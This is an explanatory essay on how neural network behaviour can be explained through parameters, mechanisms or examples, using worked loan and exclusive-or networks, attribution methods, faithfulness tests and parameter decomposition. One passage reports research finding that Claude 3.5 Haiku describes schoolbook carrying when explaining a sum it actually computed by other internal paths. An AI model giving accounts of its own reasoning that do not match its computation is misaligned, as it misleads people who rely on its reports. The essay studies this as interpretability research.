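# Explaining a neural network's behaviour by its parameters, its mechanism or examples

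## What counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label, a risk score or the next word. Its designers choose the general form of the function, and training sets the numbers inside it, called parameters, which determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the rule a trained network uses to score loan applications, so when a bank rejects an applicant because of the network's score, no programmer can look up the reason. An explanation might start from the parameters, from an account of the internal process that produced the score, or from examples, such as other applicants, altered applications or past cases in the training data. Researchers and philosophers have defended each of these as an explanation, and they disagree about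 what an explanation has to achieve.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input. Each unit in a later layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. The numbers that the units compute are called activations, and they change with the input.

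A hypothetical network for loan decisions has two inputs: the share of an applicant's income that goes to debt payments, and the number of payments she missed in the past year. Two units, A and B, sit between the inputs and the output.

- A = ReLU(10 × debt share − 4)
- B = ReLU(missed payments − 3)
- risk score = A + 2 × B

The bank refuses any application with a score above 1. Suppose an applicant spends 60 per cent of her income on debt and has missed two payments. Unit A computes 10 × 0.6 − 4 = 2. Unit B computes 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The score is 2, so the bank refuses her application. Without ReLU, the two layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, 10 × debt share + 2 × missed payments − 10. Having missed only two payments would then offset her debts, and she would score 0 and get the loan.

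Training usually starts from random parameters. The developers pick a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs on the training examples (here, past borrowers) are far from the right ones. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not typically decide the parameters' final values, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*.

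A language model is a neural network that receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. At each position in the text, an operation called attention computes how much information to draw from each of the other tokens available to that position.

### One output, a tendency, or its origin

The question "Why did the network do that?" can be about different facts. The applicant wants to understand one output, her own score. The bank's risk manager may care more about a tendency. The network gives a score above 1 to everyone with a debt share over one half and to everyone with four or more missed payments. A third person may want to know where the tendency came from, and why training set unit A's threshold at 40 per cent of income rather than 30.

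These need different evidence. Running the network once is enough to establish what happened to the applicant. A claim about a tendency also has to hold for applications nobody has tried yet. Explaining where the threshold came from requires evidence about the training data and the training run, because neither can be read directly from the finished parameters.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) define "local" and "global" explanations precisely. An explanation is local relative to another when the cases it covers are a subset of the cases the other covers. They imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. "It returns the input unchanged" is a good explanation for every positive number but is false for −1. So a local explanation can be correct and still mislead anyone who applies it to cases it doesn't cover.

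People also want different kinds of answers. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, lists why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions, as well as questions about global patterns. An applicant refused a loan probably wants to know what would have to change for her to get it (a how-to question) as much as why she was refused.

### Opaque to whom?

People often call neural networks black boxes, meaning that they are opaque. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), a paper in the philosophy of science, defines opacity as a relation between a process and a person. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if and only if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to someone who, given the kind of being they are, could not know them all. The paper concerns computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and too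 complex for any human to check. It leaves open what makes an element relevant, but gives an example: one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step as part of the justification, while another finds the same step too trivial to count.

Zednik applied the definition to machine learning and specified what an epistemically relevant element is. In his account, an element is, for example, a step in the transformation of input into output. It is epistemically relevant to a person who knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Read literally, this would mean that no system is opaque to anyone, because nobody could fail to know an element that is relevant only to people who already know it. The definition works if a relevant element is one the person *can* know and cite.

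In the loan network, then, an engineer might cite the weight of 10, whereas the applicant has no use for it and can cite the size of her debts. Zednik draws two conclusions from cases like this. Many kinds of explanation of the same system are equally legitimate, just as one can explain a human action through neurons, through computation or through beliefs and desires. They are not equally useful to everyone, though, and for many people parameter values are simply the wrong kind of element. (He goes on to match kinds of element to people's roles around a system, with the help of a scheme of levels from cognitive science.)

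Some philosophers would object to the word "legitimate". On pragmatic accounts of explanation, an explanation must stand in the right relation to its audience, and an account that produces no understanding is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reject this. For them, a derivation of an output from the network's weights explains that output however long the derivation is. Complexity only makes the output harder to understand, and understanding depends partly on the person, so one can explain something without understanding it. The disagreement is partly about a word, since both sides accept that a correct account may not help its recipient understand. But separating explanation from understanding is useful in practice, because one can check whether an account is true of the network before considering who will read it.

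### One refusal, explained three ways

A parameter-based explanation cites the learned values of the parameters. One such explanation is that the applicant was refused because the weight of 10 and the bias of −4 turned a debt share of 0.6 into an activation of 2, which the output weight of 1 turned into a score above the cut-off.

A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts produce the behaviour, what each one does and how they work together. In this case, one unit measures how far debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Its activation alone lifted the score above the cut-off, while the unit for missed payments stayed at zero.

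An example-based explanation cites inputs, which may be similar cases, prototypes (typical members of a class), training examples or counterfactuals (inputs changed just enough for the network to give a different output). For example, the loan applicant would have got the loan with the same payment record but debts at 50 per cent of her income.

In a network this small, the mechanistic answer is little more than the arithmetic with labels. But many large networks, as Zednik notes, learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual parameters, so a reader could have every weight and still not know what the parts do. A mechanistic explanation also needs more than a list of important parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a causal chain with no unexplained gaps, stated so that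 evidence could refute it. "Unit A contributed 2 and unit B contributed 0" would not be enough for them, because it leaves out what unit A measures.

### Input attribution

Many tools described as explaining a network produce something different. Input attribution, for example, gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The scores form a heatmap over the pixels for an image, or a list of weighted words for text.

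*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways to compute such scores. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP, which draws on game theory, adds a feature to different subsets of the other features, measures how much the output changes each time, and combines the results.

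For the refused applicant, the crudest version is to replace each input with zero in turn. Setting her debt share to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0, so debt share gets an attribution of 2. Setting her missed payments to zero leaves the score at 2, so missed payments get an attribution of 0. These attributions are correct but limited, since they include no learned value, no account of what happens between input and score, and no other case she could compare with her own. The zero is also easy to misread. Missed payments made no difference to *her* score, but if she had missed four, the bank would have refused her whatever her debts.

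A counterfactual explanation differs from the other forms in what the recipient gets, not in how it is computed. Zhang and colleagues stress that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal components all rely on the same few techniques. Occlusion and the search for a counterfactual input both run the network on altered inputs, but occlusion gives the recipient a score and the search gives an altered application.

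A heatmap also has to be interpreted by the viewer. Zednik argues that it can answer a why question only if the highlighted parts together look like something recognisable. He retells the probably apocryphal story of a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather in the photographs. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds, and anyone could have seen the problem. If a network relies on a subtle pattern that people have no name for, they may not recognise anything in the pixels a heatmap highlights.

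### Faithful to the network, useful to the person

An explanation can fail by misdescribing the network or by being accurate but unhelpful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Usefulness is how well it helps a particular recipient do what they need it for, such as fixing an error, predicting the next output or contesting a decision.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The company's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, another determines the last digit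 exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

That reply is what a pupil needs to check the sum on paper, but it is an unfaithful account of the model's computation. The two-path account comes much closer to what happened inside the network, though the pupil cannot use it. Anthropic cautions that the method behind it captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

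The same sum shows why matching outputs is a weak test of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. The explanation that the network carries the 1 also gives 95, but its intermediate steps don't match the network's.

An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show this with an invented case in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A system produces heatmaps over text that highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve, even though every map is false about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against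 judging faithfulness by eye, because people can only judge plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

How to measure faithfulness is less settled than the definition suggests. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model's decision-making process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Anyone with access to the model can read every weight and activation, but these show only the arithmetic. Researchers still have to test whether "it relied on the debts" is a fair description of that arithmetic, and the tests can conflict.

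*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves such conflicts for three established tests. Two of them are simple enough to try on the loan network. Sufficiency tests whether the output stays the same when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output changes when those inputs are removed. Suppose the applicant had missed four payments instead of two, and the bank explained its refusal with the single word "debt". If only her debts are kept, the score is 2, which is still a refusal, so the explanation passes on sufficiency. If her debts are removed, the missed payments alone also give a score of 2, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness.

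Shanklin and colleagues take disagreements like this to mean that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that whoever applies a test has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead of yes or no. They argue that any explanation simpler than the network loses information and will be wrong somewhere, so we should ask whether it is faithful enough for the task and the inputs at hand. "Debt" is not a faithful enough explanation for this applicant, because she could pay off everything she owes, apply again and still be refused.

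## Parameter values: when they explain and why they usually do not

### A score the applicant can check

Some models are so simple that their parameters are the explanation. Suppose another bank does without a neural network and uses one weighted sum, in which a higher number is better:

s = 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 1.5

Income is in thousands a year, and the bank approves any application with a score of 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and one missed payment scores 2.0 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the bank refuses her.

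She can learn a good deal from the three parameters. Every applicant starts at −1.5. Her income added 2 points and her missed payment took away 0.8, which left her 0.3 short. She would have got the loan with an income of 46 thousand, or with her present income and a clean payment record. For every applicant, a missed payment lowers the score by as much as 16 thousand of income raises it. If a law obliged the bank to publish its formula, she could check the refusal by hand.

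This works because there are few parameters, the inputs mean something to her, and the effects add up. Additivity matters most. A missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 whatever the applicant earns, so she can interpret that parameter on its own. She also needs to understand the inputs. If the bank replaced income and missed payments with two unexplained indices from a credit agency, the formula would be just as short, but she would learn almost nothing from it.

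Even here, the weights are easy to misread. The weight on missed payments is 16 times the weight on income, but that ratio depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in single dollars, the income weight would be 0.00005 and every score would stay the same. Saying that income "added 2 points" compares her with someone who earns nothing. Compared with an applicant who earns $50,000, her income lowered her score by half a point.

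### Inputs that move together

Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Suppose the bank also records take-home pay, and everyone in its data keeps exactly 80 per cent of their income. For all these people, 0.05 × income gives the same points as 0.15 × income − 0.125 × take-home pay. For example, both formulas give 2 points for an income of 40 and take-home pay of 32. Because they fit the data equally well, fit alone does not determine which one training produces.

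An ordinary pay rise increases the score under the longer formula, because income and take-home pay go up together and the net effect is positive, even though the minus sign makes it look as if the bank penalises people for taking home more money. The minus sign does affect applicants who keep an unusual share of their income. An applicant who earns 40 and keeps 90 per cent of it gets 2 points from the short formula and only 1.5 from the long one. Each parameter correctly describes how the formula's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. It may be a poor guide to how that input relates to repayment among real borrowers, whose inputs rarely change one at a time.

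*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a negative weight of this kind in a model the researchers built to predict apartment prices. The model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms, and its weight on the total number of rooms was negative to allow for the overlap. The researchers thought this might have confused people or looked like a mistake.

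### Showing people the coefficients

They had built the model to find out whether people use it better when they can see its parameters. In four randomised experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the model's help. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some had a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. Some saw the coefficients (the weights of a linear model) and others saw only the prediction. All participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and for ordinary apartments both models gave the same rounded price. The two-input model was about as readable as a model can be:

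price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of the four groups, behind even those who saw no coefficients, so nine numbers (eight coefficients and a constant) were apparently already too many. The researchers had not planned the comparison between people who saw eight coefficients and those who saw none.

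Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. One was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-input formula prices at $1,516,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

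In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, which omitted this step, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people, so they failed to notice that the apartment was unusual. The effect of the warning fits this account, though the experiments did not measure attention directly.

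The researchers had designed the overpriced apartments by reading the coefficients. They could see that adding $350,000 for every bathroom would produce an absurd price for a small apartment with several bathrooms. The same coefficients that helped the researchers find this flaw made participants who were pricing apartments worse at catching the model's mistakes, even though the formula was linear, short and about familiar things. The participants were laypeople using one model for one task, and engineers might do better.

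### Nine parameters for exclusive-or

A network with hidden units (the units between input and output) can be as small as the eight-input price model but much harder to interpret. The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

No weighted sum can compute exclusive-or. For any formula a × x1 + b × x2 + c, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For exclusive-or, the first pair would have to add up to 0 and the second pair to 2.

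Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2 × h2

The network has nine parameters. The four incoming weights are all 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the outgoing weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. h1 counts the ones in the input, and h2 is active only when there are two, in which case it cancels the count. This description is short and easy to check, but few people would work it out from the bare list 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0.

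Suppose someone asks how much x1 contributes, as the loan applicant could ask about her income. Switching x1 on raises the output by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. The inputs interact, meaning that the effect of x1 depends on x2, so the network has no parameter for "the effect of x1".

### The same function from other numbers

The nine numbers are also not the only ones that produce this function. Take the unit that cancels the count, list it first, multiply its incoming weights and its bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

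- h1 = ReLU(10 × x1 + 10 × x2 − 10)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = −0.2 × h1 + h2

The output is the same as before for every input, including fractions and negative numbers. Reordering the hidden units does not change the sum of their contributions. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels that increase.

Mathematicians call such changes symmetries of the parameters. A layer of 100 hidden units has 100! possible orderings, a number with 158 digits, and each unit can be rescaled in infinitely many ways. So you can learn little about a weight's importance from its size alone. In the rewritten network, the weight of −0.2 is much smaller than the weights of 10, but removing it would change the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2. Rescaling preserves the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights (10 ×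 −0.2 and 1 × −2 are both −2).

The change is like recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. The description "It counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two" is true of both versions, but their parameter values differ. An explanation that cites the weight of −0.2 relies on a number that could have been quite different without changing what the network does or how it does it.

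### The same answers by another method

Other parameters give the right answers in a really different way:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

This network measures how far apart the two inputs are. One unit comes on when x1 is larger and the other when x2 is larger. For zeros and ones, "the inputs differ" and "exactly one input is 1" amount to the same thing, so the network passes every exclusive-or test. Here are the hidden activations and the output for all three networks:

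| Input (x1, x2) | Counting network | Counting network, rewritten | Difference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 → 0 | 10, 2 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 → 0 | 10, 2 → 0 | 2, 0 → 2 |

The two methods give different answers for (2, 0). The counting network depends only on the total, so it gives the same answer as for (1, 1), while the difference network gives 2. If the training examples contain only zeros and ones, both methods fit them equally well, and the developers may not find out which one their network uses until someone enters a 2.

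This is a reason to look at parameters. No test on the four original inputs can distinguish the two methods, but someone who studies the weights can work out the difference. Comparing two lists of weights entry by entry is not enough to show whether two networks work alike, because networks can use the same method with different weights, or different methods with similar-looking weights.

Even someone who knows all of a network's parameters may be unable to settle on one account of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning any part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed exclusive-or perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted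 the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit consistent with the activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these accounts contradict one another, though all describe the same trained weights.

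Many accounts fit partly because exclusive-or has only four input patterns, which makes it an undemanding test. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of accounts fell, at least up to four gates. But the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Researchers can accept any account that predicts and controls the network well enough for their purpose, an option the paper considers, or they can demand stricter tests, but either way they need more than the parameter values.

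### What a weight does depends on the input

In the linear loan score, the weight on income has the same effect for every applicant, but a weight in a network with ReLU units may affect the output for some inputs and not others. For example, the cancelling unit of the counting network is off for the input (1, 0), so changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −200 would leave the output at 1. The unit is on for (1, 1), so the same change would alter the output.

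The counting network can be written as two scores. When the inputs sum to between 0 and 1, it computes x1 + x2. When they sum to more than 1, it computes 2 − x1 − x2. Within each range, the network is as readable as the loan score, because each input has a fixed coefficient. But the coefficients are +1 in the first range and −1 in the second, and neither appears in the list of parameters as "the coefficient of x1". A reader has to derive them and know which units are on.

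A network with two hidden units has few combinations of on and off to keep track of. Each extra ReLU unit can double that number, although not every combination will occur. In a language model, attention adds to the problem because it changes the route information takes through the model from one text to another, even though the parameters stay the same.

Changing a parameter to see what happens can therefore be uninformative. Zednik notes that it is often impossible to know in advance whether changing one parameter will transform a network's behaviour or have no noticeable effect. In the counting network, changing the weight of −2 has no effect on three of the four original inputs, so an engineer who tested only those three would conclude that the weight does nothing.

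### One feature in many units, many features in one

So far, each hidden unit has had a role we can describe in words. In larger networks, units often have no such role. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally. A network can spread one feature over many units (a distributed representation). It can also store more features than it has units by having features share units (superposition).

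Imagine a network that sorts news articles and has to keep track of whether an article is about tax, football or surgery. With a unit for each topic, the network would be easy to read. But suppose it has only two units available, u and v, which have no ReLU and can therefore be negative. Each topic counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

- u = 2 × tax − football − surgery
- v = 2 × football − 2 × surgery

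The next layer can still recover all three topics:

- tax detector = ReLU(2 × u)
- football detector = ReLU(2 × v − u)
- surgery detector = ReLU(−2 × v − u)

For an article about football alone, u is −1 and v is 2, so the football detector gives 5 and the others give 0. The detectors work just as well for articles about tax alone or surgery alone. But sharing also causes interference. An article about all three topics makes both u and v zero, as does an article about none of them. If such articles are rare, the network loses little and saves a unit.

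The weights of u are 2, −1 and −1, which don't fit any single topic. The combination 2 × v − u, a direction in the space of activations, represents football, which neither unit represents alone. Someone who examined this network one weight or one unit at a time could therefore record everything correctly without finding the football direction.

Méloux and colleagues mention that units encoding several concepts are a known obstacle in language models. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues more generally that a single neuron (another name for a unit) is often a poor basis for an explanation. Its arithmetic is simple, but looking at the neuron alone does not reveal how it contributes to the network's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for larger patterns, such as features and circuits, and some have developed methods that split the parameters into pieces meant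 to be understood individually.

Zednik invents an example of such a pattern. A loan network could combine many facts about an applicant into an internal category close to "foolhardy". An applicant who had once fallen for a Ponzi scheme might look harmless to a bank clerk but still get a high risk score. An engineer who wanted to change this behaviour would want to know about the category. The file contains all the weights that produce it, but nothing marks them as belonging together.

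### How short can a true description be?

The most obvious objection to explaining a network by listing its parameters is that the list is too long. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) point out in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* that going through all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is impractical. At one parameter per second, it would take about 5,500 years.

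A long list of parameters can have a short summary, though. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 linear neurons. A network of that size can have 25 million connections, but these connections follow a pattern that confines the network's activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe its state at any moment. Whether a trained network has a similarly short description depends on how much pattern there is in its weights.

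Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, are pessimistic about explaining networks that do difficult things. Researchers have a complete description of a trained image classifier, including every weight and operation, and can compute anything they like about it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know no one who feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights. In their view, meaningful understanding has so far always needed a compact description, and a network of this kind may not have one.

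The argument depends on where a network's knowledge comes from. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. No such rules are known for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into books, but each rule they add leaves much unsaid. Recognising everyday objects is even harder to compress, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from any others. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them. A system that knows about balloons and thousands of other things has to store such facts about each of them somewhere.

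As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable parameters, and even the shrunken networks were not readable.

They conclude that, for now, the best way to understand a trained network is through the process that made it. The code that defines a network and trains it to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines. Students learn to understand that code and can adapt it to new problems, which would be hard for someone who had only the finished weights.

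This is good advice for someone who wants to build another network, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, who wants to know about her own score rather than where the network came from.

The argument about compression also concerns a description that could replace the network. Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard for a useful description, which is that it would let people write a powerful image classifier or Go program without training one. Explaining one behaviour takes much less, just as one can explain how a dictionary is arranged without reciting its entries. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified accounts of narrower abilities, such as the control of eye movements, may be useful.

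Researchers have even tried to meet the high standard for a small enough part of a network. Rabiza describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the units that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. They set out to state the algorithm in terms people could follow and then to rebuild it from scratch in a new network. Detecting curves is very different from recognising balloons, so success with curves is little evidence of how compactly anyone could describe balloon recognition. But it does suggest that people can describe some parts of a network more compactly than others.

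### Complete, but nothing selected

One reply to all these complaints is that the parameters and the architecture together determine the output for every input, so an account that lists them leaves nothing out. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the complaints are about our limitations as readers.

The reply is right about completeness. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher whom Rabiza quotes, compares the parameters to a binary computer program (the ones and zeros that a computer executes) and the architecture to the machine that runs it. Someone who has the program can run it on any input and reproduce whatever it does, but may still have no idea how it works.

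Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. A person can have one of these without the others.

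Given the weights and an input, one could in principle trace the response of every unit in a network through to the final classification. Creel allows that, in this sense, one can know how a smaller network's algorithm is built into its code. But one would still not know what the learned algorithm is, or how much each unit contributed to the result. Researchers usually know the *learning* algorithm, which is different from the learned one, so they can understand the training code thoroughly while hardly understanding the trained network.

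The exclusive-or network would easily pass a common test of transparency. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Creel objects that tracing one input to its output is not enough, because that path might be unusually easy. For example, the only traceable path in a program could be one that leads straight to an error message. Similarly, the counting network seems only to add when its input is (1, 0), so a person who had traced only that calculation would be wrong about what happens at (1, 1).

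The parameters are "complete" only in the sense that they determine the output of the mathematical function. A real output also depends on the machine that computes it, which is the concern of run transparency. In Creel's example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt the data. A published list of weights would not show such a fault.

The list of parameters also does not show how good the training data were. If a score for predicting reoffending uses the number of previous arrests, and the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the score has the same bias. Nobody could discover this from the formula without knowing how the arrest data were produced.

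Even when the list of parameters is complete, explaining an output means selecting from it, and the right selection depends on the question. The counting network gives 0 for (1, 1) but 1 for (1, 0) because the second input turns on the cancelling unit, which a bias of −1 keeps off when only one input is 1. If the question is instead why (1, 1) gives 0 rather than 1, the bias is not the parameter to cite. The output is 0 because the cancelling unit's outgoing weight is −2, and a weight of −1 would have given 1. The two answers cite different parameters from the same nine, so a person given all nine can answer both questions only if they can already pick out the parameters that matter.

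Most of the work in explaining a large network by its parameters is picking out the ones that matter. If the law that obliged the bank to publish its loan score applied to a network with billions of parameters, the applicant would receive a file that determined her score exactly but gave her nothing she could contest. The file would be more useful to someone who already had a hypothesis. For example, someone who suspects that an exclusive-or network works by counting can use its parameters to compute the output for (2, 0), and an output of 2 would disprove the hypothesis.

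## Splitting a network's parameters into interpretable parts

In the network that sorted news articles, no single weight stood for football, nor did either of the two hidden units. Parameter decomposition aims to regroup a network's parameters into parts that each do one job. If researchers could collect the right weights into a "football part", they could explain the network's behaviour by its parameters in terms a reader understands.

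### A matrix as a sum of pieces

The weights between two layers form a matrix, a table of numbers with a row for each unit and a column for each input. Here is the matrix W of the news network. From here on, we call the network's two units p and q, because u and v have a fixed meaning in this field.

| | tax | football | surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| q | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Parameter decomposition writes a matrix like this as a sum of simpler ones, W ≈ Σ u·vᵀ. Each u·vᵀ is a matrix built from two lists of numbers. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix, and there is only one thing it can do: combine the inputs into a single number, using v as the weights, and pass that number on in the fixed proportions u. So v determines what the piece reads, and u determines what it writes. Three such pieces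 add up exactly to W:

| Piece | Reads (v: tax, football, surgery) | Writes (u: p, q) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Football | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Surgery | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −2) |

For an article only about football, the football piece reads 1 and writes −1 to p and 2 to q. The other pieces read 0 and write nothing.

The network splits into three pieces even though it has only two units. Standard ways of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, would give at most two. Parameter decomposition allows more, so it can separate features that share units. In a real network, v usually combines hundreds of activations instead of picking out one labelled input.

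### Four conditions on the pieces

There are endless ways to split any matrix. For example, the news matrix is also the sum of its two rows, with one piece writing only to p and the other only to q. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), led by the interpretability company Goodfire, sets four conditions for a good split.

The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and both splits of the news matrix do. As few pieces as possible should also matter on any one input. The split by rows does worse on this requirement, because both rows matter for an article about football, but only one of the three topic pieces does.

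Removing the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly and in any combination, must also leave the output unchanged. The test has to cover any combination because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose the news network had two more pieces that both read football, one writing (5, 0) and the other writing (−5, 0). The sum would still be W, and removing both at once would change nothing, so both would pass as unimportant if they were only removed together. But removing only the second changes the output. A football article then gives p = 4 and q = 2, so the tax detector gives 8 and the football detector gives 0.

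Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worse case that the same condition excludes, in which each training example has its own component, fitted to reproduce the network's output on that example and switched off for all others. Together, these components would form a lookup table that matched every output without showing how the network computes it. The table fails when components made for other examples stay on. The condition also matters for combining explanations, because if one set of components accounts for one input and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together should still work on both.

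Finally, each piece should be simple, since otherwise the whole network could count as a single piece. Being rank one helps but isn't enough. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of pieces that did two unrelated jobs, one for strongly positive input values and the other for strongly negative ones. They therefore give a piece that matters on N occasions a penalty of roughly N × log₂(1 + N). The penalty is about 25 for one piece that matters 8 times, but about 19 in total for two pieces that matter 4 times each, so training favours separating the jobs.

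### From attribution to an adversary

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes each component as a full set of parameters for the entire network. For each example, the method scored how much each component contributed to the output and kept only the highest-scoring components. It worked on toy models, but every component took up as much memory as the network.

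Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed later that year, replaced these components with rank-one pieces. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a piece needs 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. It also replaced the fixed number of top scorers with a second neural network, which learns to predict each piece's causal importance on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). A training step then goes roughly like this:

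1. Run the original network on some inputs and record its outputs.
2. Let the second network assign an importance g to every piece.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, and run the network with these altered weights.
4. Adjust the pieces and the second network so that the outputs come closer to the originals, while pushing the importances towards zero.

For a football article, the football piece would have an importance of 1, so its multiplier would stay at 1. The tax piece would have an importance of 0, so its multiplier could be anything from 0 to 1.

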